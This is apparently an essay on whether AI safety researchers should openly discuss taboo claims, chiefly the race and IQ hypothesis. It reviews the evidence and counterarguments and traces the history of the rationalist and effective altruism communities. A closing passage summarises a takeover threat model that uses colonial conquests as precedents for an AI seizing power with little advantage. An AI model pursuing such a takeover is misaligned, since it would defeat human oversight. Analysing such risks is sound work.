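# Should AI Safety Researchers Discuss Socially Taboo Empirical Claims?

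## What the dispute is about and how it reached AI safety

AI safety is a field of researchers, organisations and funders who try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its core technical problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People in the field disagree about how to treat taboo claims, which are empirical claims that people are socially punished for stating or treating as open questions, whether or not the claims are true. Most of the argument concerns race and intelligence. A group-difference claim is that populations differ on average in some trait, without specifying a cause. The most heavily punished claim is the contested hypothesis that genes explain a substantial part of the average IQ gaps between racial groups.

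A researcher on an alignment team might think a taboo empirical claim is probably true, or might have no opinion and want to read the literature and discuss it. Colleagues who find out might not care, or they might argue, ask for discretion on social media, or decide they would rather work with someone else. Which of these responses is reasonable depends a good deal on what the researcher has done, and people arguing about the subject often have different acts in mind.

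### Five acts

The least public act is to consider the claim privately, by reading the studies, weighing them and forming some degree of belief. Nobody can enforce a rule against this, and hardly anyone proposes one. People do disagree about whether colleagues who learn of the belief may draw conclusions from it about the believer's judgement or character.

Colleagues who discuss the claim can catch mistakes that someone reading alone would miss. They also have to sit through the conversation, and a colleague who belongs to the group under discussion has more at stake than the others.

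Publishing a claim creates a lasting record, reaches readers who know nothing else about the author, and attaches the employer's name to the claim whether or not the employer wants that. But a writer who sets out a claim in full has to supply evidence that readers can check. They can't test the vague references to "certain facts" that writers often use instead.

Hosting someone who promotes the claim gives that person an audience, even if the host disagrees with the claim and the talk is about something else. In 2020, an effective altruism group in Munich cancelled a talk by the economist Robin Hanson. The organisers worried that one of his ideas would harm gender equality if it caught on, and they did not want to help it spread. They did not expect the talk itself to do any damage.

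Hiring creates the closest association, because the employer pays the person and colleagues work with them every day. An employer can think a candidate's research is excellent, expect them to treat everyone decently, and still fear that other good people will decline to join. This fear led Resolution, an alignment research organisation, to withdraw a job offer in 2026 from a researcher who had published controversial opinions.

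A person can consistently defend private inquiry and refuse to host a speaker, or dislike a colleague's posts and think it wrong to deny anyone a job over them. Evidence about one act is also weak evidence about another. We can learn little about the downsides of reading a book from a scandal over a public statement, and the intellectual benefits of reading widely do not show that an organisation should invite a particular speaker.

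### Taboos, information hazards and topic rules

AI safety has a technical term, "information hazard", for one of the several reasons communities avoid discussing things. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a standard example. Bostrom expressly excluded harm from false information. The term has since become common enough among people who work on existential risk that Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* set out to clear up misconceptions about it.

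A claim is taboo because of how people treat someone who states it, while information is hazardous because of the harm it can cause once it spreads. The pathogen sequence is hazardous, yet nobody shuns a virologist for knowing it. A false claim can be taboo, but it cannot be an information hazard on Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. Anyone who calls a group-difference claim an information hazard therefore concedes that it is true. Someone who thinks the claim is false, and dangerous for that reason, is arguing that it is misinformation and has to show the error.

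The two ideas overlap in places. Bostrom's typology includes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target or disliked by others. One of his examples is the women of early modern Europe whose supposed knowledge of birth control may have exposed them to accusations of witchcraft. The typology also includes an "ideological hazard", in which true information combines with false or incomplete beliefs and leads someone in a bad direction. Group averages could plausibly do harm this way, because a reader who wrongly treats an accurate average as a fact about every individual can act unjustly on it. Bostrom catalogued such harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he warned that clumsy suppression often backfires because secrets attract attention.

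A rule that keeps a forum on topic has a different purpose. A chess forum that removes posts about abortion has taken no view on abortion. Such a rule is topic avoidance if the community states it openly and applies it to every side. One way to tell it from a taboo is to ask whether moderators would also remove a post arguing for the opposite conclusion. If a forum deletes arguments for a genetic explanation of IQ gaps but leaves up the rebuttals, its topic rule functions as a taboo.

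Much of early AI safety grew out of LessWrong, a web forum that has had both bans on hazardous ideas and norms about which topics to discuss. In 2010 a user posted a thought experiment, later known as Roko's basilisk, about a future superintelligence that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, considered the idea a potential information hazard and banned discussion of it for five years. He had earlier given much milder advice about discussing politics.

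### From a mailing list to national politics

Several of the people who shaped AI safety corresponded in the 1990s on an email list run by the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists who hoped to use science to overcome human limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson as members, along with the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Wei Dai. Max More, the movement's founder, also recalled Bostrom and Yudkowsky taking part, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the group as libertarian as well as transhumanist, and credits it with a lasting influence on online intellectual culture. In 1996, Bostrom sent the list an email about race and intelligence that caused a scandal when it resurfaced in 2023.

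In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He later wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in 2006, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong as its offshoot. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and a few similar blogs. Its members try to reason more accurately by drawing on probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many took the risk of superintelligent AI seriously long before most academics did.

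The community's best-known norm about political argument comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Yudkowsky argues that once people know which side they are on in a political debate, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. He therefore advises against using examples from contemporary politics to make points about science or rationality. His example of what to avoid is a textbook puzzle in artificial intelligence about whether Richard Nixon, as both a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist. He objects that the puzzle distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

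The advice was narrower than a ban on politics. Yudkowsky called politics an important domain in which individuals should apply their rationality, and denied that he was asking anyone to be apolitical. He wrote that a writer whose subject really was the banning of evolution from school curricula should "go ahead and talk about it", without blaming the whole Republican Party. The essay does not mention race or IQ, or prohibit any empirical claim. Some members still came to treat it as a ban on politics, while others took it to cover only partisan loyalty, and they have argued about it ever since. A 2012 post that links to the essay is titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer".

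Money and careers in AI safety came largely through effective altruism (EA), a movement, named in 2011, that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and then tries to do it. Its adherents came to see reducing existential risk as a moral priority, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement as a heavy influence on AI safety's course. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came to share one community, held together by career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The sums have become large. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in 2026 that Resolution had raised $160 million in its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff. Richard Ngo, who has worked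 at DeepMind and OpenAI, has described the AI company Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of EA.

The research literature also grew. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. The count is low partly because a language model assigned each paper to a single class from its title and abstract, and the definitions placed discrimination under AI ethics. Even so, it suggests that the dispute over taboo claims takes place mainly outside research papers, in forum posts, talks, tweets and hiring decisions.

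Then AI became a matter for governments. Open letters, international summits and state-run safety institutes followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By June 2026, Laura Hiscott (2026) was covering AI safety's entry into the political mainstream in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Advice to keep contemporary politics out of one's examples is much harder to follow when the subject is AI regulation than when it is logic, and posts on LessWrong changed accordingly. Those that link to Yudkowsky's essay now include "Making a conservative case for alignment" from 2024 and "What Washington Says About AGI" from January 2026.

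### Why openness and caution both have a hold on the field

AI safety began as the defence of an unpopular claim. Through the 2010s, a machine-learning researcher might grant that an AI system could in principle improve itself beyond human control, and then go back to ordinary work. Others called the arguments sloppy because they lacked equations. Bostrom had described the general mechanism in 2011, when he wrote that some topics attract crackpots, serious academics avoid them for fear of looking flaky, and important research may then go undone. People who lived through this learned to distrust arguments of the form "respectable people do not discuss that". They also built institutions outside the universities and, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts it, shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

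This history supports a general willingness to hear unpopular arguments much more than it supports any particular one. The early advocates of AI risk were right that their subject deserved attention, but many claims are unpopular because they are wrong, and being right about one question does not make someone reliable on an unrelated one.

The fear of scandal has equally concrete origins. AI safety needs the trust of outsiders because it wants legislators to regulate, companies to slow down and the public to believe its warnings. The field is also small and tightly connected, so one person's remarks can easily harm everyone else in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising the work of Ahmed and colleagues, notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the outsized influence on policy of a relatively small group. Race is an especially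 risky subject because some critics already connect the field's intellectual roots to eugenics, as Silva and Oduro do, drawing on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres.

### Three positions

Advocates of open discussion argue that avoiding taboo claims damages the field's thinking and honesty, so its members should be free to examine and state such claims like any others. Those who would leave the subject alone argue that it has little or nothing to do with AI, and that discussing it loses the field allies, recruits and trust it needs for its actual work. Those who reject the claims argue that they are wrong and harmful, and that treating them as respectable open questions is also harmful.

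Besides whether the claims are true, these camps disagree about four questions. The first is whether group-difference claims bear on anything AI researchers need to know. The second is whether silence on one subject teaches people to avoid other subjects too. If it doesn't, irrelevance is a good reason to move on, but if it does, even a taboo on an irrelevant subject could do harm. The third is how much harm the controversy has done so far, counting both the people driven away by open discussion and those driven away by its absence. The fourth is credibility, since researchers who ask the public to believe alarming things about AI have to persuade people that they report what they find and that they have the public's interests at heart.

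## What is claimed about group differences, and whether AI work depends on it

People who argue about race and intelligence often treat three claims as one: that average test scores differ between racial groups, that the gap has a particular cause, and that it should change how people treat one another. The hereditarian hypothesis is a version of the second claim, that genes explain a substantial part of the gap. Someone can accept that average scores differ and reject the hereditarian hypothesis, as most geneticists do. Someone can also accept both and deny that they are a reason to treat a job applicant or a neighbour differently.

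### The gap in test scores

Psychologists scale IQ tests so that a reference population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray, put the average gap between Black and White Americans at about 15 points. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block criticized the book's explanation of that gap but did not dispute its size.

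School tests suggest that the gap later narrowed. *Future Cognitive Ability* converts the reading and mathematics scores of American 17-year-olds to an IQ scale on which White students averaged 100 around 1980. By 2012, Black students' average had risen from 81.5 to 91.1 and White students' to 102.3, so the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 11.1. Hispanic students' average rose from 86.9 to 93.6. These tests measure what students have learned at school, so the figures are only a rough guide to IQ.

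With gaps of this size, the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a random member of the lower-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other about 24% of the time when the averages are 15 points apart, and about 30% of the time when they are 11 points apart.

Herrnstein and Murray denied that biased tests produce the gap, and the LessWrong post *"The Bell Curve" by Charles Murray* (2021), a review of their book, quotes their reasons. A test biased against Black applicants should underpredict how well they later do at college or at work. The book reports that hundreds of studies looked for this pattern in the major standardised tests and overwhelmingly did not find it. It adds that the gap is wider on questions that look culturally neutral than on questions that look culturally loaded. An American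 Psychological Association task force also concluded in 1996 that the gap did not come from any obvious bias in how psychologists construct or administer the tests.

But accurate prediction does not show that a test measures innate ability. If bad schools lower both a student's test score and college grades, the score will predict the grades very well. Comparisons between countries have worse problems. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that a well-known dataset of national IQs took its figure for Equatorial Guinea from a school for disabled children in Spain.

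### Lewontin's seeds

The best-known argument about the cause of the gap starts from heritability, which is the share of a trait's variation within one population, in its actual environment, that is associated with genetic variation. Herrnstein and Murray put the heritability of IQ among White Americans at 60%, but estimates vary a lot with the method. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (Lala and Feldman, 2024) reports that models that allow parents to pass on culture as well as genes give 29% to 42%. High heritability among White people does not show that genes explain any of the gap between White and Black people, but people who make this argument infer that genes probably explain some of it.

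In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed why this does not follow, in a reply to the psychologist Arthur Jensen. Suppose a farmer plants one handful of seed corn in rich soil and another from the same bag in poor soil, keeping conditions identical within each plot. If the plants in the rich plot grow to 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 centimetres, and poor soil takes 30 centimetres off any plant, genetically matching seeds in the poor plot will grow to 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. The variance is 200 square centimetres in each plot. All of it is genetic, because the plants in a plot share the same soil, so heritability is 100% in both. Yet the 30-centimetre difference between the plots' averages is due entirely to the soil.

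The same heights are also consistent with a genetic gap in the opposite direction. If the plants in the poor plot were genetically disposed to grow 10 centimetres taller on average, and the soil reduced their height by 40 centimetres instead of 30, the measured heights would be the same and heritability would still be 100% in each plot.

Some behaviour geneticists replied that Lewontin had picked a freak case. Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, prove that the point is general. Let δ_G be the difference between two groups' average genetic contributions to a trait, and δ_E the difference between their average environmental contributions. The gap that researchers observe is δ_G + δ_E, and the "between-group heritability" is:

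δ_G² / (δ_G + δ_E)²

Nothing in the formula refers to heritability within either group. It also cannot tell researchers which group has the genetic advantage, because squaring removes the sign. Here are four ways to get a 15-point gap, with positive numbers favouring the higher-scoring group:

| Genetic difference | Environmental difference | Observed gap | Between-group heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
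| 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 0.11 |
| −5 | 20 | 15 | 0.11 |
| 20 | −5 | 15 | 1.78 |

Jensen often cited another equation, which does express between-group heritability in terms of within-group heritability. But to use it, a researcher must know what share of the genetic variation lies between the groups, which is what is in dispute.

### The longer hereditarian argument

Hereditarians reply that Lewontin refuted an argument they never made. In *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* (2000), the philosopher Neven Sesardic shows that Jensen repeatedly denied that one can infer a genetic gap from heritability alone. Jensen argued first that high heritability within groups limits which environmental explanations could work, and then that evidence about particular environments rules out the remaining ones. James Flynn, a leading critic of the hereditarian hypothesis, agreed that this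 was Jensen's argument and complained that too many opponents had used Lewontin's example to avoid answering it.

*The Bell Curve* gives a numerical version of the first step. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If heritability is 60%, the environment accounts for the other 40% of the variance, or 90, and one standard deviation of environment corresponds to the square root of 90, about 9.5 points. For the environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, the average Black American would need an environment about 1.6 standard deviations below the White average, or at roughly the sixth percentile of White environments. Herrnstein and Murray found this implausible because the two groups differ by much less than that on measures such as parental income and school quality.

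Block answers with the Netherlands, where the average score of 18-year-old men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. Genes cannot change that much in thirty years. By the same arithmetic, about 99% of the 1982 group must have had a better environment for IQ than the average member of the 1952 group, and nobody knows what improved. The American rise has been slower but long-lasting, at around 3 points a decade for about a century, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

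The Dutch figures show that a very large environmental effect can escape the usual measures of income and schooling, so the failure of those measures to account for the American gap is weak evidence for a genetic cause. The figures do not show that the environment caused the American gap. Jensen's first step also assumes that whatever makes the groups' environments different varies among people within each group. The seed example calls this assumption into question, and being treated as Black in America is an obvious candidate for a difference that does not vary in this way.

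### Adoption, ancestry and DNA

Adoption studies offer a more direct test, because children of different races grow up in fairly similar homes. The largest, the Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study, tested children adopted by White families at an average age of 7 and again at 17. At 7, adoptees with two White biological parents scored 2.5 points above those with one Black and one White parent, and 14.7 points above those with two Black parents. At 17, the gaps were 7.1 and 16.2 points. Hereditarians interpreted the wider gaps as a sign that genes have more influence as children grow up.

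Thomas (2016), in *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, found a more ordinary explanation. Nine of the 25 White adoptees had dropped out by the second round of tests, and those nine had tended to score low. Correcting for this reduces the gaps at age 17 to 3.5 points for the mixed-race children and 11.7 points for the children with two Black parents, so the larger gap did not widen. The 11.7-point gap still needs explaining, but the children with two Black parents had also joined their families about two years later than the mixed-race children, after more and worse placements.

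Two smaller studies found the opposite pattern. In one, seven mixed-race adoptees averaged 119.9 and 17 White adoptees averaged 113.0. In the other, nine children with two Black parents averaged 118.0 and 14 mixed-race children averaged 116.5. The second study also found that Black children in Black adoptive families scored 13.5 points lower than Black children in White ones. Thomas concludes that the hypothesis of no racial difference in equal homes fits the data at least as well as the hereditarian one. But the samples are tiny, and Thomas's own rough estimate for adoptees with two Black parents is still about 92.

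Researchers have also studied whether test scores rise with the share of European ancestry among people of mixed ancestry. Schraiber and Edge show that if they do, the slope gives only the sum of the genetic and environmental differences. For example, if Americans treat lighter-skinned people better, scores would rise with European ancestry even if the groups did not differ in any gene that affects intelligence. Comparing siblings removes some of the problem, but people may treat a lighter-skinned sibling better too.

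Comparing two populations' average polygenic scores does not easily avoid these problems. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, and it is often much less accurate in populations unlike the one it was built from. Lala and Feldman report that a score for educational attainment, built from 1.1 million people of European ancestry, explained 11 to 13% of the variation in attainment among Europeans and only 1.6% among African Americans. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that European-based scores for smoking, drinking and similar traits kept an average of 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

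Much of the loss in accuracy is technical. The variants in a score are often neighbours of the ones that affect the trait, and predict it only because people tend to inherit them together. Which variants are inherited together, and how common each one is, differ between populations. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, attribute 70 to 80% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry to these two factors for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. Lala and Feldman think unequal environments matter more for education.

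Polygenic scores for education also partly reflect the home a person grew up in. *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education* found that they explained 7.4% of the variation in years of schooling among people raised by their biological parents, but 3.7% among adoptees. For height, the figures were nearly the same for both groups. Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018) warn in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences* that small errors in the estimated effects can also add up over thousands of variants into a large false difference between populations. *The Bell Curve Revisited* used DNA to test other claims in *The Bell Curve* but not its racial claims, because polygenic scores do not allow an unbiased comparison across continental ancestries.

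### Where researchers stand

Most geneticists who have addressed the hereditarian hypothesis reject it. Lala and Feldman, who study evolution and population genetics, write that no scientific evidence supports substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races. They argue that many genes each have a small effect on intelligence, and that random drift would be very unlikely to push so many of them in the same direction in one population. Natural selection could do so, but they know of no convincing reason why it would have favoured intelligence more in Europe than elsewhere.

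Professional bodies have mostly addressed whether race is a biological category, rather than what causes the gap. The American Society of Human Genetics said in 2018 that genetics does not divide humans into biologically distinct subcategories, and the US National Academies and the main American association of physical anthropologists have also said that race is not a biological category. A hereditarian could accept this and still hold that average gene frequencies differ between the groups that society calls races. The American Psychological Association's task force did examine the cause of the gap. It found no good support for a genetic explanation and little direct support for explanations based on caste and culture, and it concluded that nobody knew the answer.

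Surveys of intelligence researchers offer more support for the hereditarian view. In 1984 Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman sent a questionnaire to 1,020 scholars, mainly in psychology and education, and 65% replied. Of these, 45% thought that both genes and environment contributed to the gap between Black and White Americans, 15% said environment alone and 1% said genes alone. The rest thought the evidence insufficient or skipped the question. When Heiner Rindermann and colleagues ran an online survey in 2013 and 2014, only about a fifth of those invited responded. Respondents attributed about half of the gap to genes on average, and conservatives attributed more of it than liberals did. Because the response rate was so low, that average may mostly reflect who chose to answer. Few respondents in either survey were geneticists.

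The hypothesis still has academic defenders. The psychologist Russell Warne (2021), in *Between-Group Mean Differences in Intelligence in the United States*, argues from five lines of evidence that genes cause more than 0% of the American gaps. That is a much weaker claim than the hereditarian hypothesis, since a genetic contribution of half a point would make it true. Vox's *There's still no good reason to believe black-white IQ differences are due to genes* (2018) quotes a simpler argument, that any two groups which differ genetically should be expected to differ at least slightly on every trait. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the genetic difference is, and it gives no reason to expect that difference to favour the group that currently scores higher.

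The claim about how people should treat one another would not follow even if hereditarians were right. An employer who has an applicant's test results and work samples learns very little more from the average of the applicant's group. A genetic cause would not show that the gap is permanent. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol in people whose genes raise it. And hardly anyone thinks a person's rights should depend on a test score.

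### Israel, East Asia and Africa

Richard Ngo thinks that people who ignore heritable IQ will misunderstand important things about the world. Replying to a commenter on LessWrong, he gave two examples. One is why Israel has been so good at defending itself against much larger neighbours, along with the last few centuries of Jewish history. The other is why the economies of East Asia and Africa grew so differently over the past century. He called the reply quick and low-effort, so it would be unfair to treat it as his full case, but the examples are specific enough to test.

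Heritable IQ is only one possible explanation for Israel's military record. Others are conscription, American aid, a nuclear arsenal, and opponents who coordinated badly and often organised their armies to prevent coups. Israel's 15-year-olds also scored below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in the 2022 mathematics tests. Claims of exceptional Jewish IQ usually concern Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, but a large share of Israeli Jews come from Middle Eastern and North African families. Ngo could reply that a small, very able group matters most in intelligence work and weapons design. That is possible, but education could explain the group's ability. Lala and Feldman think a culture that prizes learning explains high Ashkenazi scores better than the popular theory that medieval moneylending selected for intelligence. That theory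 assumes strong selection and little intermarriage. A trait that changes over many generations also cannot explain why Israel won so quickly in 1967 but was caught off guard in 1973 and 2023.

Timing is an even bigger problem for the growth example. South Korea was about as poor as Ghana in 1960. China stagnated under Mao and grew rapidly after the reforms of 1978, though its gene pool was essentially the same. North and South Koreans share their ancestry, yet the average South Korean now has more than twenty times the income of the average North Korean. Botswana was one of the fastest-growing economies in the world for decades after independence. Heritable IQ cannot explain differences like these, but institutions, war, disease, trade policy and schooling all can.

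It could still explain part of what remains after economists account for everything else, but nobody has good enough data to check. Besides the problems with national IQ figures, scores rise as countries get richer, so a correlation between IQ and wealth does not show which causes which. The adoption studies do not support Ngo much either. Korean children adopted by Belgian families averaged 118.7 on an IQ test with 29-year-old norms, but about 100 after Thomas adjusted for the rise in Belgian scores since the norms were set. One of the other two studies of East Asian adoptees still shows an advantage, perhaps because most of the children grew up in prosperous, highly educated homes.

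Neither example is about AI. Ngo argues that the subject matters to the field because of its bearing on politics, and because people who only half accept a taboo belief never work out its implications. The commenter he was answering had guessed that very few prominent LessWrong posts depend on heritable IQ gaps, and had suggested collecting four or five popular posts that went wrong by ignoring them. Such a list would be much better evidence that the subject is relevant to AI than the history of Israel is.

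A researcher who tests whether a language model deceives its overseers doesn't need to know the average IQ of any human group, and neither does an analyst working out how to verify a limit on AI chips. Engineers who check hiring software for racial bias need to know that average scores differ between groups, since the gap may affect the software's output, but they can measure that effect without knowing what caused the gap.

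### How useful is a truth nobody can act on?

Another LessWrong commenter questioned whether being right about a taboo subject does anyone much good. In the commenter's example, you live in Salem in 1692 and know that there are no witches. You can save some money on counter-curses, but if you try to organise your neighbours around this knowledge, they may well kill you. Understanding why the trials are happening would be more useful, because it might help you survive them. On this view, researchers have more to gain from studying how taboos work than from settling whether a particular taboo claim is true.

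Someone else objected that taboo truths tend to matter more than other neglected truths. Atheism and evolution were once taboo, and whole societies acted on the assumption that they were false. Somebody also has to know a truth privately before it can become common knowledge.

Both commenters have a point about Salem. The trials wound down after ministers and the governor lost confidence in testimony about spectres, so doubts about the evidence saved lives once people with power shared them. But the comparison assumes that the taboo belief is true, and the hereditarian hypothesis has far less support than the claim that witches don't exist. Witchcraft was also the whole subject of the trials, so a closer parallel to AI safety would be a Salem shipbuilder deciding whether to bring up witches at work.

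### Intelligence enhancement and borrowed definitions

Human intelligence enhancement may be the most direct link between the genetics of intelligence and AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that humanity should stop building ever more capable AI and use the time to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve alignment. One proposed method is embryo selection, in which parents create several embryos and use polygenic scores to choose among them. Anyone assessing this plan has to talk frankly about heritability and about whether the selected children would grow up in time.

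Researchers working on embryo selection do not have to discuss the cause of racial gaps. Embryo selection compares potential siblings, so its usefulness depends on how well a score predicts differences within a family. The finding about adoptees matters here because a score that gets half its predictive power from the home will do less for parents choosing among embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Ancestry matters too, since a score that works for European families may be nearly useless to Nigerian ones, but this is a problem of accuracy and does not involve group averages. The taboo could still hinder this work if it makes scientists or funders nervous about the genetics of intelligence in general.

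AI researchers have also borrowed definitions from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that an early version of GPT-4 showed signs of general intelligence. The first version took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. The editorial had 52 signatories and appeared during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It also puts the average IQ of Black Americans at around 85 and says the cause of differences between groups is unsettled but could involve genes. Critics objected to the citation, and the Microsoft team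 removed it from a later version.

The team could drop the citation without redoing any of its experiments. GPT-4 had written working code and drawn a recognisable unicorn in a graphics language, and neither result depended on what the editorial said about race. Psychometrics may still mislead AI researchers in another way. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but a machine's strengths need not cluster like that. Researchers can test machines to investigate how those strengths cluster.

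## The case for speaking openly

Richard Ngo's main argument for open discussion concerns what people do with a taboo belief once they have half accepted it. Other advocates base their arguments on recruitment, the nature of moral equality, or the duties of researchers. Most of these arguments would hold even if the hereditarian hypothesis were false.

### Believing something and carrying on as before

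Ngo compares his trouble discussing politics with AI safety people to the trouble they had discussing AI risk with mainstream machine-learning researchers in the 2010s and early 2020s. Those researchers would often concede that AI could be dangerous and then carry on as before. Ngo thinks this was partly because rebuilding a worldview around a new belief is hard. Researchers also had social and professional reasons not to try, and some were scared of where the belief led.

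Ngo thinks many people in AI safety, particularly around LessWrong, now do the same with political heresies. They are honest enough to admit that a taboo claim might be true, but they never work out what else would have to change if it were. One of his examples is a blogger who listed a genetic explanation for racial disparities among four possibilities and immediately joked about loving Hitler. Another is a friend, one of the most curious people he knows, who responded to a controversial topic by asking whether it even mattered. Ngo thinks the friend would have played with the idea first on any other subject. He says he was in a similar state of mind for a long time and needed to feel socially safe before he could leave it.

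Both anecdotes have more ordinary explanations. The blogger may have been mocking how readers treat anyone who mentions genes, and "does that matter?" is a sensible question about most topics. Ngo's case would be stronger if he showed that people ask it much more often about taboo claims than about uncontroversial claims with equally little practical use.

The analogy with machine learning does not strictly assume that the taboo claim is true. The researchers would have been making a mistake even if they had thought dangerous AI only 20% likely, because a 20% chance of catastrophe is plenty to act on. But the analogy does assume that the claim is reasonably probable and that a lot follows from it. If A is the claim and B is some other belief, then:

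P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. So becoming more confident in A should change your confidence in B by the rise in P(A), multiplied by the difference between P(B | A) and P(B | not A). The invented numbers below show how much that difference matters:

| Claim (A) | Other belief (B) | Rise in P(A) | P(B \| A) | P(B \| not A) | Change in P(B) |
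|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could improve itself beyond human control | AI research could end in catastrophe | 20 points | 55% | 5% | +10 points |
| Genes explain much of the racial IQ gap | Discrimination by employers is the main cause of a racial gap in some profession | 20 points | 30% | 50% | −4 points |
| Genes explain much of the racial IQ gap | A particular test will catch a deceptive AI model | 20 points | 60% | 60% | 0 |

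A machine-learning researcher who ignored the first row ignored a serious danger in their own field. But an alignment researcher who thinks the hereditarian hypothesis has some probability of being true, and goes back to testing models, may have worked out the third row correctly.

Ngo could answer that nobody knows these conditional probabilities in advance, because people discover what follows from a belief by thinking about it freely, and a mental block stops them. That is a fair point, and it makes "I can't see why it would matter" weak evidence from someone who has never looked. But Ngo has looked, and says he found many important implications. The one he offered in the same post was that people's capacity to deceive themselves about taboos is so strong that developers should take care to prevent anything similar in AI systems. People can learn that lesson just as well from taboos about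 religion or sex, so it doesn't depend on any claim about race.

Hindsight also makes the analogy look stronger than it is. People often concede that something is possible and then carry on as before, and they are usually right to. A geologist may admit that a large asteroid could hit the Earth next year and still keep mapping rocks. The machine-learning researchers stand out because the possibility they neglected turned out to be important.

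Ngo's critics on LessWrong gave other reasons for resisting his politics. One commenter said that every man under 30 they had talked to privately at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue popular with rationalists, had fully absorbed IQ differences into his worldview. The commenter disagreed with Ngo because they thought his argument made huge leaps, relied on blogs and scattered sociological studies, and treated obviously false claims about elites as common knowledge. People who confide in one commenter are hardly a representative sample, but if the report is even roughly right, a mental block cannot be the only reason readers disagreed.

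The post they were discussing covered ethnonationalism, IQ, the managerial class, government debt and AI, so a reader could agree with most of it and still vote against it. Another commenter complained that Ngo had alluded to taboo facts without stating them. He therefore gave no evidence for them, and readers could not check whether he was right. Others pointed out that the American debate about race and IQ does not transfer well to Britain, and that Ngo had declined to answer a detailed objection to his account of the gold standard.

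Ngo conceded much of this. He agreed that much of his political thinking was sloppy, and said he was giving up precision to make faster conceptual progress. He regretted a talk he had given at an effective altruism conference, and distinguished between thinking sloppily with collaborators and broadcasting sloppy thoughts to the world. He wanted people on LessWrong to "riff" with him, but recognised that this was unrealistic to expect from a public forum on such subjects. In his defence, he recalled that mainstream researchers had once dismissed LessWrong's arguments about AI as sloppy too, and that the forum had been right to press on.

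It was, but plenty of sloppy arguments from the same period went nowhere. Exploratory thinking is useful when someone later turns the good ideas into claims that others can test. Anyone who wants open discussion of a taboo subject has a special reason to turn ideas into testable claims, because readers who get only hints take on the social risk of the conversation with nothing to evaluate. Ngo might reply that people hint because of the taboo, and his critic accepted that the vagueness was understandable.

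### Conquest as a precedent

In 2026 Ngo also argued that fear of taboo subjects weakens thinking about AI strategy. He made the argument in a message to Resolution shortly before it withdrew its job offer to him. Much of AI safety is about what happens when a more capable party gains power over a less capable one, and Ngo thinks colonialism is probably the best example. He wrote that people's discussions of AI risk would be much less vague and abstract if they were less scared of analysing historical power struggles honestly.

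He named one big exception, the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo asked how small groups of Europeans had seized large regions so quickly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI system might take over without an overwhelming lead in technology or a large share of the world's wealth.

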